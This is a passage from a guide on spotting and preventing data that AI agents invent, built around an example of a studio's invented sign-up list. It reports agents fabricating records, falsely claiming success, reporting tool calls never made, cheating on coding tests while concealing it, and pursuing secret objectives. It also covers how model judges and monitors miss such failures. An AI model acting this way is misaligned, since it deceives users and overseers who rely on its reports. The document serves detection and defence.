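She should keep a list of everything she planted and remove it afterwards. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how planted material can spread. The disease was "bixonimania", supposedly a condition of the eyelids. By April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was calling it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini was attributing it to blue light. Some chatbots mentioned it when people asked about discoloured eyelids without naming the disease. If those chatbots had picked up the planted text, they had a source, but it was false. An invented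 customer left in the studio's files would give next month's agent a false source too.

### Names that repeat

If there is no outside source to check the table against, the table itself may still show signs that its data was invented. These signs are much weaker evidence than a failed check against an outside source, and some have become weaker as models have improved.

Language models reuse names. For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) had 20 models write 44,782 short stories in four languages and recorded the characters' names. They measured the chance that two characters picked at random share a name. That chance is the sum of *c*(*c* − 1) over all the names, divided by *N*(*N* − 1), where *c* is the number of characters with a given name and *N* is the total number of characters.

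With no special instructions, it was 7.3% on average, and the name a model used most accounted for more than a fifth of its characters. At that rate, about 20 people on a list of 93 would have the same name. Real names are far more varied. In French, Leo is the top name in both the stories and the birth register, but it makes up 16.6% of the characters and only 0.7% of births.

An invented contact list will rarely be so obvious. Names for fiction are more fanciful than names for customers. The models also wrote each story separately, while a model writing a table has its earlier names in context and can avoid repeating them. Repeats are therefore easier to spot across tables from separate sessions than within one table.

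Comparing the table with a list of typical AI names, such as Elara and Elias, would miss many invented names. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned each model's 20 favourites, the models overused other names instead, and one called 44 characters Hemlock. The ban also made the names less realistic, as the share of English names found in the US register of given names fell from 52% to 20%. A more elaborate procedure, in which the model proposed several sets of names and the overused ones were rejected, cut the chance of a shared name to 0.4%. So a lack of repeated names is poor evidence that the people are real.

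### Digits, correlations and gaps

When people or models make up numbers, they tend to favour certain digits. In many real measurements the last digit is close to random, so about 20% of values should end in 7 or 8. Among 93 ages, that is about 19, give or take four, so 30 would be suspicious but not proof of fabrication.

First digits are a less useful guide. In naturally occurring figures such as invoice amounts, small first digits are more common than large ones. Benford's law gives the probability that a value begins with digit *d* as log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), which is 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9. Auditors use this to catch people who spread their invented digits too evenly. But *Benford's Curse* (2025) found that the digits in a large collection of training text follow the law closely, and that models tend to produce small digits when they get a number wrong, so amounts invented by a model may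 pass this test. The test also doesn't work for phone numbers, which don't follow Benford's law.

Columns in real data also tend to be related. People who sign up early usually pay early, and people with the same surname often share an address. A model can fill each column plausibly and still leave out these links. Real records are untidy as well. If about 10% of the phone numbers on the studio's earlier lists were blank, the chance of finding no blanks in 93 rows would be roughly one in 18,000. The lack of blanks may have an innocent explanation, such as a form that now requires a phone number, so the owner should find out how people signed up before reading much into it.

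### The clinical trial that never took place

The best-known case of this kind of checking dates from 2023. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (2024) describes how a group led by the eye surgeon Giuseppe Giannaccare asked GPT-4 to make up data on 300 patients to show that one type of corneal transplant worked better than another. A real trial of 77 people had found similar results for the two types for up to two years.

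At the request of the journal *Nature*, the biostatistician Jack Wilkinson and his colleague Zewen Lu examined the dataset. Many patients' names didn't match their recorded sex. Too many ages ended in 7 or 8. Eye measurements taken before the operation didn't correlate with those taken afterward, although measurements of the same eyes should be related.

In *AI's data fakery is 'scary', but the problem is already huge*, Wilkinson told Hanson that every such dataset he had seen so far "would fall down under even modest scrutiny". Andrea Taloni, one of the researchers who made the data, replied in effect that they had used a single simple prompt, and that a forger could fix each flaw with another prompt.

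In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o produce 12 datasets for three fictional studies and ran 304 forensic checks on them. They found 103 signs of fabrication (33.9%), including mismatched names, first visits on weekends, miscalculated ages and very weak correlations. They then gave a customised version of the model detailed instructions for avoiding these flaws. The 12 new datasets showed 14 signs (4.6%), and four passed as authentic.

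Fourteen flags may be no more than real data would produce. If each check wrongly flagged 5% of genuine datasets, 304 checks would produce about 15 false alarms. But an agent that fills a gap in a contact list isn't following a forger's instructions, so the owner's case is closer to the first 12 datasets. Some of those signs are easy to look for in a sign-up list, such as bookings dated on days when the studio was closed.

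### How well the signs work on newer models

The statistical signs of invented data depend on the model that produced it. In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) compared results tables from real research papers with tables that a model had invented for fake papers on the same topics. The invented tables were too regular, with more repeated values, more columns that rose or fell neatly, and fewer decimal places. Three doctoral students who judged 50 tables did only moderately better than chance.

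A program trained on tables from GPT-4o did far better, but only on that model's work. With a threshold that wrongly flagged about 5% of the real papers, it caught 93.3% of the papers GPT-4o invented and 21.8% of those the newer GPT-5.2 invented. Training it on GPT-5.2's tables might restore much of the lost accuracy, but someone checking a table seldom knows which model produced it, and the models keep changing.

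How much to trust a flag also depends on how common invented tables are. Suppose 100 papers out of 1,000 contain invented tables, all written by GPT-5.2. The program would flag about 22 of these papers and about 49 of the other 900, so more than two-thirds of its flags would be false. Huang and colleagues recommend using the program to decide which papers to examine by hand, not as evidence of fabrication by itself.

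The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* also warns that invented patient records can be statistically plausible and raise no flags. Checking that the rows agree with a known summary doesn't help much either. *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets* found that GPT-4o's invented records came closer to a real hospital dataset when the prompt included that dataset's summary statistics.

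Arithmetic can still prove some tables wrong. The GRIM test, one of the methods the review lists, checks whether a reported average is possible for the number of people involved. Suppose the agent says that twelve participants rated the workshop from 1 to 5 in whole numbers, with an average of 4.30. Their ratings would have to total 51.6, which is impossible because whole numbers always add up to a whole number. The nearest possible averages are 4.25, from a total of 51, and 4.33, from a total of 52. The owner can reject the 4.30 without contacting anyone, although she can't tell whether the agent invented the ratings or only miscalculated their average.

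## Question the agent, and use other models as checkers

Tracing rows and writing to people take time, so the owner will probably start by asking the agent whether the list is real. The agent's answer is useful only if it would be different for a real list than for an invented one.

### "Are you sure?"

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measured how often models change their answers when simply asked to double-check them. They chose exam-style questions that a model answered the same way every time, whether right or wrong, and then wrote "Please double-check your answer" up to three times. Depending on the model, this changed 0% to 21% of the right answers and 3% to 40% of the wrong ones. GPT-6 Luna changed none of its right answers and only 2.8% of its wrong ones.

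So when a model stands by its answer, that is very little added evidence that the answer is right. If half of each model's first answers were right, about 51% of the answers that GPT-6 Luna keeps after double-checking would be right, and the figure would be at most 60% for all seven models tested. The study left out questions on which a model's answers vary, and models might reconsider more often on those.

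Suggesting an answer to an agent can mislead it. When the user insisted on a wrong answer, the two GPT-6 models abandoned a correct one in 3% to 25% of conversations, depending on the kind of pressure, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in at least 96%. If the pottery studio's owner asks "Weren't there fourteen people?", the agent may produce a table with fourteen rows even if that number is wrong.

Asking the agent to rate its confidence helps a little more. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had six models answer finance questions from a folder full of irrelevant files and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. About 85% of the 564 answers rated 90 or higher were right, compared with only one of the 25 rated below 60. A low rating is therefore a good warning, but the models rarely gave one.

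### Requests that can fail

A better request has an outcome that the owner can check outside the agent's reply. Suppose an agent has delivered a list of 93 contacts:

| Request | What would expose an invention | What the agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| "Which message did row 40 come from?" | No such message exists | Name a real message that doesn't support the row |
| "Open that message now and copy the line" | The trace shows no call, or the result doesn't contain the line | Write a plausible line without opening anything |
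| "List where you searched, and every row you found no source for" | The trace shows fewer searches than the reply lists | Leave some rows out |

The last request in the table also makes "I found nothing" an acceptable answer, and models abstain far more often when the prompt offers that option.

The owner should make these requests in the session that produced the table, while the tool results are still in the context window. She should also check the trace afterwards, because an agent can report an action it never took. In a second experiment, Basta and colleagues had models act as support agents that could change a customer's email address. In 20% of the conversations where the customer had passed the identity check, Ministral 8B reported the change without calling the tool.

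### When agents admit an invention

Agents often don't tell users about shortcuts they mention in their own reasoning. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which coding agents cheated on tasks whose tests conflicted with the specification. In 97% of them, the agent noted the conflict in its written reasoning. It told the user at least part of what it had done in 55%, and in 34% it knew and said nothing. Two other models labeled the episodes. The figures describe the agents' reports, so they don't show how the agents would have answered a direct question.

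An agent may admit a fabrication only after the user has found the evidence. Sánchez documents a session from September 2026 in which Claude Fable 5 gave accurate tables of results but made up what one of the project's scripts did. It also wrongly claimed that a research paper lacked a test. It admitted this about 50 minutes later, after Sánchez had challenged the inconsistencies and checked the source documents. This is a single case, but it suggests that the owner should trace a few rows before asking the agent about them.

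Training can make admissions more common. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges. In each one, the model gave a right or wrong answer to a school-level question, the user asked whether it was true, and the model replied honestly. The researchers then gave the model longer tasks with a secret instruction, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when they cost far more. GPT-4.1 without this training always denied having a secret objective when asked directly. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and it confessed to an objective it didn't have in at most 1% of the comparison runs.

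This result applies only partly to the studio's table. The model could report its secret instruction because the instruction was in its prompt, but no text records that an agent made up a row. The trained model also admitted to having the instruction whether or not it had followed it. Training made the model confess more often, but it still pursued the secret objective as successfully as before.

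Without such training, a model's tendency to admit failure can depend on chance. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles 20 times, changing only the random seed. The training rewarded correct solutions and ignored what the model wrote about its failures. The 20 versions solved a similar share of the puzzles (34% to 49%) but admitted anywhere from 26% to 90% of their failures. A 32-billion-parameter model's admission rate also varied widely, though its success rate varied more than the small model's. An owner whose agent has been honest about missing files therefore can't assume that the next version will be.

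Models also confess to things they haven't done. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), researchers questioned models trained to have hidden quirks, along with a comparison model that had none. The comparison model produced a specific, alarming confession that matched none of the quirks, and most of the confession's details followed from the wording of the question. False confessions can also be consistent. Kutsyk and Zieliński found in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) that an earlier method for making models describe their hidden behaviour kept reporting wrong behaviours when it missed the right one. Their own method detected all seven behaviours they tested but only roughly halved the rate of wrong reports.

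### Apologies and explanations

A model produces an apology the same way it produced the table, by predicting text that fits the conversation. In AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, the user complained in a new conversation that ChatGPT had recommended hiring a giraffe as chief executive. ChatGPT had never given this advice, but it apologised and explained that it had relied too much on "charisma, universal appeal, and a commanding physical presence". It did the same for an ordinary complaint about when to plant radishes.

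A detailed explanation is no better as evidence. Sarkar (2024) points out that when someone asks a model to explain an output, the model runs again to generate the explanation and doesn't read out the process that produced the output. Claude Fable 5 called its false claims "statements I invented to sound complete", which may be accurate, but the model had no record of its motives to consult. The Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked" has the same weakness.

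Some of what an agent reports about itself can be useful even if Sarkar's argument is right. If the result of the folder search is still in the context window, the agent can correctly report that the folder was empty, and the owner can check this in the trace. But she can't use the trace to check the agent's explanation of why it filled in the table anyway.

She can test an admission by asking the agent why it invented a row that she knows is real, such as Dana Ortiz's. If it apologises for that row as well, its apology is very weak evidence that it invented Tom Reed's row. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) notes that the familiar reply "you're exactly right, I got that wrong" often precedes another error, so a corrected table needs the same checks as the original.

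### Ask again in a fresh session

The owner can also ask for the same records several times, each time in a new session that doesn't include the earlier answers. The agent should return the same value every time if it reads it from an email, but its answers will tend to vary if it makes the value up, because many values are about equally plausible.

The idea is a few years old. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method that samples several answers and looks for disagreement. Semantic entropy, which researchers introduced in 2023 and developed further in 2024, measures the disagreement after grouping answers that mean the same thing. In an example from *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025), "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think" go into one group. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group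 *i*, the entropy in bits is:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

It is zero when all the answers agree. With ten answers, it reaches its maximum of 3.32 bits when they are all different. Suppose the owner asks each of these questions in ten fresh sessions:

| Question | Answers | Entropy | Where the value came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did Dana Ortiz sign up? | 3 May, ten times | 0 bits | Dana's email |
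| When did Tom Reed sign up? | Seven different dates, one of them three times and another twice | 2.65 bits | Invented |
| What is Tom Reed's email address? | The same Gmail address nine times, another once | 0.47 bits | Invented |

The method exposes Tom's date but only barely catches his address. A model asked for an address will often combine the person's name with a popular provider, so it tends to make up the same address each time. If it does this 80% of the time, the chance that three sessions all give that address is 0.8³, or about 51%. If it picked a date at random from a 30-day month, the chance of three matching dates would be about 0.1%.

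Researchers know this weakness well. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, and *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) both conclude that comparing repeated answers can't catch an error that a model makes consistently. Much of the later work has tried to reduce the computation required. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025), for example, develops a more efficient way to estimate the entropy.

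A new agent session may also have access to earlier work. If the agent saved its invented table in the studio's folder or in its memory notes, ten new sessions will all find it and agree. The Village's agents had all recorded the contact list in their notes, so new sessions of all four would probably have confirmed that it existed. Before she asks again, the owner should turn memory off and move the earlier table somewhere the agent can't read it. Switching to another company's model helps less than one might expect, since Gemini and ChatGPT both gave out Fernando's phone number.

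Two sessions can also disagree without either one inventing data. One might search the inbox and the other the shared folder, or one might stop at the first page of results. The owner should therefore doubt any row that changes between sessions and trace it first, but still needs a source for the rows that stay the same.

### Agents that wrongly report success

Companies that run many agents can't question each one, so they often have a model judge read the record of a run and decide whether the agent did its job. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested how well such judges catch agents that claim success when they have failed.

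The study covers two collections of runs. The first has 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, in which models from eight families handled requests such as refunds and flight changes. A program compared each conversation's final database state with the correct one and found 1,730 failures, which Advani sorted by the agent's closing message. The second collection has 1,879 failed runs from AppWorld, a test in which agents use email, payment, music and other apps. Those agents recorded in a database whether they had succeeded.

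| Setting | Failed runs | False success | Admitted failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 76% | 24% | Not counted |

The AppWorld figure excludes runs in which the agent reported no result, as well as two agent designs that never reported failure. The customer-service models reported between 13% (GPT-5.2) and 79% (Qwen3-Max-Thinking) of their failures as successes. In its written reasoning, the Qwen model tended to argue that the action should have worked rather than check whether it had.

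In telecom, unlike the other customer-service settings, the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. This may have kept the agents honest, since the customer would soon have contradicted a false report. But Advani treats this only as a hypothesis, because telecom was the only such setting and produced just 15 false successes. Its tasks may also have differed in other ways.

### Why model judges miss them

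Advani scores each checker by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For the customer-service runs, this is the probability that the checker gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect checker scores 1.

| Checker | Customer service | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Best model judge | 0.64 | 0.54 |
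| Simple text classifier | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Advani tried five judges with several prompts, including one that asked for a step-by-step review and one that supplied the full task specification. No combination scored above 0.65 on the customer-service runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best result, when the agent's closing message was missing.

The closing message appears to be a large part of the problem. Among failed runs, three of the judges rated those that ended in an honest admission as much more likely to have failed than those that ended with a confident claim. The gap was 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Confident closings are usually true, which may be why judges rely on them. The customer-service runs include 8,146 real successes and 616 false ones, so if every real success ended confidently, only about 7% of confident closings were false.

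The AppWorld score of 0.54 is much weaker evidence against judges. All of those runs had failed, and the AUROC measures how well the judges' scores separate false successes from admitted failures. Advani asked the judges whether the agent had completed its task, so a judge that correctly answered "no" every time, with equal confidence, would have scored 0.5. The classifier had an easier job because it had learned to tell these two groups apart.

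### Simple classifiers and their limits

The classifiers count words and pairs of words, such as "has been", and learn which ones are typical of false successes. For AppWorld, they count the agent's calls to the apps instead. When the agent mostly read data and then reported success, the report was often false.

Advani reports that when each method could flag 10% of the runs, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge because the two tests had different shares of false successes. The published precision figures imply that they made up about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test and nearly half in the judge's. Even a perfect checker limited to flagging 10% of the runs could have caught only about a fifth of the false successes in the judge's test. AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are, so the gap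 between 0.64 and 0.83 is the better comparison.

Half of the runs the classifier flagged were false alarms, so a person still has to review each flagged run. The classifier also works poorly outside the setting it was trained on. A classifier trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored below 0.7. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind raised the score of the simplest version to about 0.8, but the studio owner is unlikely to have that many.

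The customer-service labels are imperfect too. A program assigned them by looking for phrases such as "successfully" and "I cannot" in the closing message, and a person who checked 200 of them agreed with 91.5%. The classifier's score barely fell when Advani removed the closing message, so relearning those phrases doesn't seem to be the main reason it scored well. The judges were older models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, and today's models may do better.

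### Give the checker access to the inbox

Advani's judges could read the tool results in most of the tests, but none could look up the final state of the database. A judge in the airline tests that could open the booking would not have needed to weigh the agent's tone. A checker should therefore be able to see the underlying system as well as the agent's account of it.

Giving the checker a narrow question also helps. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a checker that looks for answers with no basis in anything the agent ran or read. The researchers planted the correct answer in runs that the checker had cleared. The checker flagged 36 of the 38 answers that no executed code had produced, and only 2 of the 45 that executed code had written. Kaynar and colleagues' code-based monitor makes a similar comparison.

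For the sign-up list, the owner could open a second model in a new session with read-only access to the inbox and the shared folder. She should give it the table without the first agent's summary or memory notes. For each row, the model should return the message and the exact line that support it, or "none found". She can then check a few of the quotes herself and add some made-up rows to see whether the model rejects them.

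A checker that sees only the table and the agent's explanation can judge little more than whether they sound right. Adding a second such checker doesn't solve the problem, because models can agree and share the same error, as *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) warns.

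## Set agents up to report missing data

The owner has less to check if her agent reports at the start that it has no list. Adding a few lines to the agent's system prompt takes almost no effort. Building better tools and memory takes a developer's time, and retraining a model is usually a job for the company that made it.

### A line that reports failure

Sethi and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash to start each answer with the line "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED". The model was to choose FAILED if the tool had returned an error, no data, a redaction, unreadable text or data in the wrong form. Dishonest responses fell from 97 to 6 of the 688 test items (14.10% to 0.87%). The researchers chose this instruction from five candidates using half of the business systems in their test, then ran it once on the other half, so the result is less likely to be due to a lucky pick.

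Two weaker instructions told the model to check the tool result but gave it no status line for reporting a failure. Adding a check to the prompt left 6.54% of responses dishonest. Replacing the instruction to rely on the tool's value with the check left 4.51% dishonest. The researchers conclude that the model needs an approved alternative to answering. The status-line instruction also defines failure, which may explain part of its advantage.

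The line also worked in the prompts of three agent frameworks, though less well. Dishonest responses fell from 28.29% to 6.09% with CrewAI's prompt, from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex's, and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents'. All these tests used one model, which is now old.

Software can check for the line and hold back any reply that lacks it. Nearly half of the replies without the line contained a fabrication, while more than 99.6% of those marked FAILED were honest. Someone still has to read the replies that include the line, because a few correctly said FAILED but then gave a false reason for the failure.

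None of the test items had a working tool, so the study doesn't show how often the line makes a model withhold a valid answer. Suppose the studio's agent handles 1,000 requests and gets no usable result for 50. At the rates above, the line would cut dishonest answers from seven to fewer than one. But if it also made the agent withhold 2% of the other 950 answers, the owner would lose 19 good ones. The 2% is made up, but prompts can make models withhold too much. Moon's small models declined nine in ten questions once the prompt offered abstention. The owner can measure the loss by asking for twenty records she knows are in the folder and counting how many the agent marks FAILED.

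### Four fields for a report

Zhu and colleagues compared their ordinary prompt with two alternatives. One was a plain instruction to disclose the limitation and make no unsupported claims. The other required four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action.

| Share of replies | Ordinary prompt | Plain instruction | Four fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim of success | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
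| Fabricated detail | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Useful reply | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

The plain instruction helped some models much more than others. It cut Claude Sonnet 5's rate of false claims from 34.0% to 3.0%, but Nemotron Super 3's rate fell only from 26.5% to 20.5%. With the four fields, no model's rate exceeded 2.0%.

The four fields also reduced false claims of success when the user demanded a choice between fixed answers. With them, the first three models tested made eight such claims in a total of 600 replies. Even if all eight came from the 120 forced-choice requests, the rate for those requests would be 6.7%, compared with 85.0% under the ordinary prompt. So a studio owner who insists on a yes or no would probably still learn that the list is missing.

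The researchers changed the wording, the rules and the layout together, so they can't tell which mattered most. The graders could also recognise the four-field replies by their layout, which may have influenced their grading. As in the status line test, every task involved a failure, so the high usefulness scores show that the models still helped after a failure, but not that they would give a full answer when the tool worked.

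### What an honesty instruction misses

Kaynar and colleagues added a short clause telling agents to report unavailable data and never to make up a value that no tool had returned. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% of runs, while correct answers fell only from 45.6% to 44.9%. Since these agents could often still reach the right answer by another route, the small drop in correct answers is some evidence that a mild instruction doesn't make agents give up too easily.

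The clause helped most when the agent received an explicit error. After a "permission denied" message, fabrication fell from 15% to 6%. With partial data, it didn't improve, going from 38% to 40%. If an agent mistakes half a file for the whole file, it won't recognize its answer as fabricated, so a rule against fabrication won't stop it. To catch this, the agent has to check whether the data is complete.

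### A sample instruction and an honest report

The following instruction combines the status line with the four fields and adds a status for incomplete data. Nobody has tested this exact wording.

> Start any answer that depends on stored data with "Data status: FOUND", "Data status: PARTIAL" or "Data status: MISSING". Choose PARTIAL unless you can confirm you have every record, for example by comparing your row count with the source's own total. Then give your evidence, what you could not establish, and the next step. Leave unknown cells blank rather than filling them from a pattern or your own notes. Do not send or import anything from a PARTIAL list without my approval. Reporting that the data is missing counts as finishing the task.

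The last sentence follows Kaynar and colleagues' guidance to their monitor that an honest report of a failure is the correct outcome when no other route exists.

If nobody saved the studio's sign-up list, a good report might read:

> Data status: MISSING
>
> Evidence: I searched the shared folder for "sign-up" and "workshop" and found no list. My own note says "Workshop went well, 12 sign-ups", but it includes no names and no source for the number.
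>
> Limitation: I don't know whether anyone ever saved a list. I can't see deleted files or the instructor's mailbox.
>
> Next action: Could you ask the instructor whether anyone wrote the names down? Bank deposits may identify some of the people. I have not created a list or contacted anyone.

The agent leaves out an apology, which would add nothing, and names two places where the owner might still find something. It doesn't treat the failed search as proof that the list never existed, and she can check each search in the trace.

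### Tools that report gaps

A developer can also change what the agent sees when data is missing. In the main test by Sethi and colleagues, every dishonest answer followed a tool result that indicated success, so a tool that returns an error instead should get more honest answers. This is an inference, and the researchers list testing it as future work.

In the closest test of this, Kaynar and colleagues changed only what the tool returned. Replacing a misleading partial result with a statement that the data was unavailable more than halved fabrication. It also raised correct answers from 42.0% to 60.5%, probably because more agents looked for another source. When the tool returned an empty result, fabrication was only slightly more common than with the statement, and 55.6% of answers were correct. Labelling empty results as unavailable data may therefore help less than flagging partial ones.

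| Problem | What a tool might return now | A clearer result |
|---|---|---|
| No matching file | Success, with an empty list | "No file matched 'sign-up' in the Workshops folder. Other folders not searched." |
| Redacted column | Success, with "[REDACTED]" in each row | "Error: this account cannot see email addresses." |
| Result cut off | Success, with 50 rows | "Incomplete: rows 1–50 of 100. Fetch the rest before counting or adding." |
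| Unreadable value | Success, with "#Zx!!" | "Error: the stored value is unreadable." |

A search can correctly return nothing, for example if nobody has signed up yet. Calling that an error would mislead the agent, so the tool should report what it searched. For a cut-off result, the suggested message keeps the real rows and adds a warning. The experiment removed the partial data instead, so it doesn't show whether a warning works as well as removal.

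The message also has to reach the model. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. According to Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a tool should set the "isError" field to report a failure the model should see. A protocol error goes to the software instead and never reaches the model. Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors* records a change to the standard that puts errors about badly formed requests in the tool result, so the model can correct its call.

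Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* (2025) recommends writing specific error messages and adding instructions to any truncated result. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, limits tool results to 25,000 tokens by default. Anthropic gives this advice mainly to save space and help agents finish tasks, and reports no test of whether it prevents invented data. The article also recommends a tool that searches contacts over one that returns the whole address book. Such a tool should state how many contacts the book holds, or the agent may mistake the matches for the full list.

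A tool can report only the gaps it can detect. It can compare the number of rows it returns with the database's own count, but this check won't reveal that the instructor forgot to enter three people.

### Notes with a source and a status

An agent that correctly reports today that a list is missing may still find an invented one in its notes next week. Each note should therefore record its source, its date, and whether anyone has confirmed it. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) describes a stored item as a history of entries, each with a value, a time and a provenance. A correct memory system returns the latest value as current and shows older ones only on request. If the agent noted twelve sign-ups and the instructor later counted nine, a search of the notes should return nine.

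Some designs keep evidence apart from the model's conclusions. *Eywa* (2026) stores the original material unchanged and treats the facts a model extracts from it as a revisable index. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) requires every stored claim to point to at least one piece of source material. Under that rule, the studio's agent couldn't save its twelve invented rows as facts without attaching a source.

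However, the attached sources are often incomplete. Liu and Zhao found that about 60% of the notes whose citations didn't support them had support elsewhere in the earlier conversation. The model Gemma kept 58.0% of these valid notes when it checked them against their citations alone, and 95.5% when it saw more of the history. A note with a weak citation should therefore be marked as unconfirmed until someone has searched further, rather than deleted.

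Recording the status of stored information helps, but not reliably. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that propose a standing arrangement, such as declining all sales pitches. Each conversation had two versions, one where the user accepts the proposal and one where the user ignores it. To pass, the assistant must later act in the first case and ask for permission in the second. Adding the status to a stored proposal raised the pass rate from 9% to 34% for a Qwen model and from 7% to 41% for a DeepSeek model, while a Gemini model stayed near zero. When one memory product supplied more proposals without their status, the share of ignored proposals that the Qwen model acted on rose from 26% to 53%. The study concerns permission, not invented data, but a placeholder that loses its label causes the same kind of confusion.

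The safest place for a placeholder's label is inside the value itself, though this design suggestion is untested. A separate remark such as "replace before sending" can be lost when notes are condensed, as AI Village's organisers suspect happened with o3. In "guest1@example.invalid", the warning is part of the address, so it remains wherever the address is copied intact. Email software can also refuse to send to any address ending in ".invalid".

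### Correct the note as well as the agent

Telling an agent it is wrong may not change what it has stored. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had users make doubtful claims in one chat and tested whether the agent still relied on them in a new chat. They tried several remedies on the model MiniMax-M3 in two agent frameworks. The figures below are for later questions on the same subject.

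| Remedy | Still relied on the claim (Hermes-Agent) | Still relied on the claim (OpenClaw) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| The user takes the claim back in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| The agent treats every note as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

Across all the tasks, agents that had saved nothing still went along with the claim in 30.0% and 32.6% of runs, so editing the note removed most of the harm that memory added. Strongly instructing agents before the first chat not to save such claims worked about as well. But after two requests to edit the notes, about three-quarters of the saved claims remained, so the studio owner should open the notes herself and search for every copy of the invented list. These tests used opinions and methods that users had proposed, so the percentages may not apply to invented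 records.

A corrected error can also return. *KEEPER* (2026) traces a case in which an agent's memory wrongly placed it in a bathroom. One update corrected the location to the kitchen, but a later update made it wrong again. This is only one case, but it is a good reason to check the notes again after a few sessions.

The agent also needs a rule about what can replace an existing note. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) suggests accepting a reliable correction from the user or an update from a trusted tool, but not an unsupported statement by the assistant. Under this rule, Adam's message to the Village's agents would have replaced their belief in the lost responses, and a later remark from o3 couldn't have restored it.

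An agent may need to rely less on its notes if it can look up the original material. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes an experimental feature of its coding agent, Codex, that keeps earlier context windows searchable, so the model can look up an old tool result missing from its notes. OpenAI gives no figures for the feature's effect on invented data.

### A check before the agent acts

An invented contact list does more damage once the agent starts writing to the people on it. The Village's organisers responded to their agents' email campaigns with an instruction, but agents don't always follow instructions, and Replit's agent didn't. It is safer for the software to hold each message until it passes a check.

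For a mailing, the software can compare every recipient with the addresses in the mailbox, the sign-up form or another source that the agent can't write to. In the hypothetical case of 93 contacts and a mailbox with eight outside addresses, this check would block at least 85 emails. A short program can do this without a model's judgment.

Checking the addresses doesn't catch false statements in the message, such as the Village's claims about Heifer, so a person should approve the text too. Approving the first email isn't enough if the agent rewrites each one, because later versions can become less accurate.

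The owner would soon tire of approving everything, so she should only have to approve actions that are hard to undo. Anthropic notes that tools using the Model Context Protocol can carry labels showing that they make destructive changes or reach outside systems. The agent could then search the studio's folder freely but would need approval to send, delete or import. The status in the notes can also be used to block any mailing to a list marked "rebuilt, unconfirmed". Chen and colleagues built a check of this kind, which compares important actions with the recorded status of an agreement, and it improved the agents' behaviour in the setups they tested.

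A model can do some of the reviewing. OpenAI reports that its Auto-review system cut safety failures in a computer-use test from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 2.4% to 1.8% for the more careful GPT-6 Astra. The test covered harmful actions in general, so it doesn't show how many invented recipients a reviewer would catch. Checking recipients against the mailbox takes less computation and is easier to trust.

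### Training that rewards admitting a gap

Developers often improve models by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts at tasks. Ordinary versions can make confabulation worse. *KARL* (2026) reviews research from 2025 in which rewarding only correct answers made models abstain less and hallucinate more. According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), Yin and colleagues found that such training increased invented tool use even when it used only maths problems and no tools. Instructions in the prompt helped only slightly, and training on preferred answers reduced the problem but made the models less useful. Their test gave models no tool, or only an unsuitable one. That may explain why prompts helped so much less than in the study by Sethi and colleagues, where the model had the right tool and only had to report that the tool had failed.

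One remedy is to reward abstaining separately. *TIAR* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Wei and others (not the *Hubble* team) that scoring correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions differently reduced hallucination. The difficulty is choosing the reward for abstaining, *r*. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, a model that is right with probability *p* should answer only when *p* is greater than *r*.

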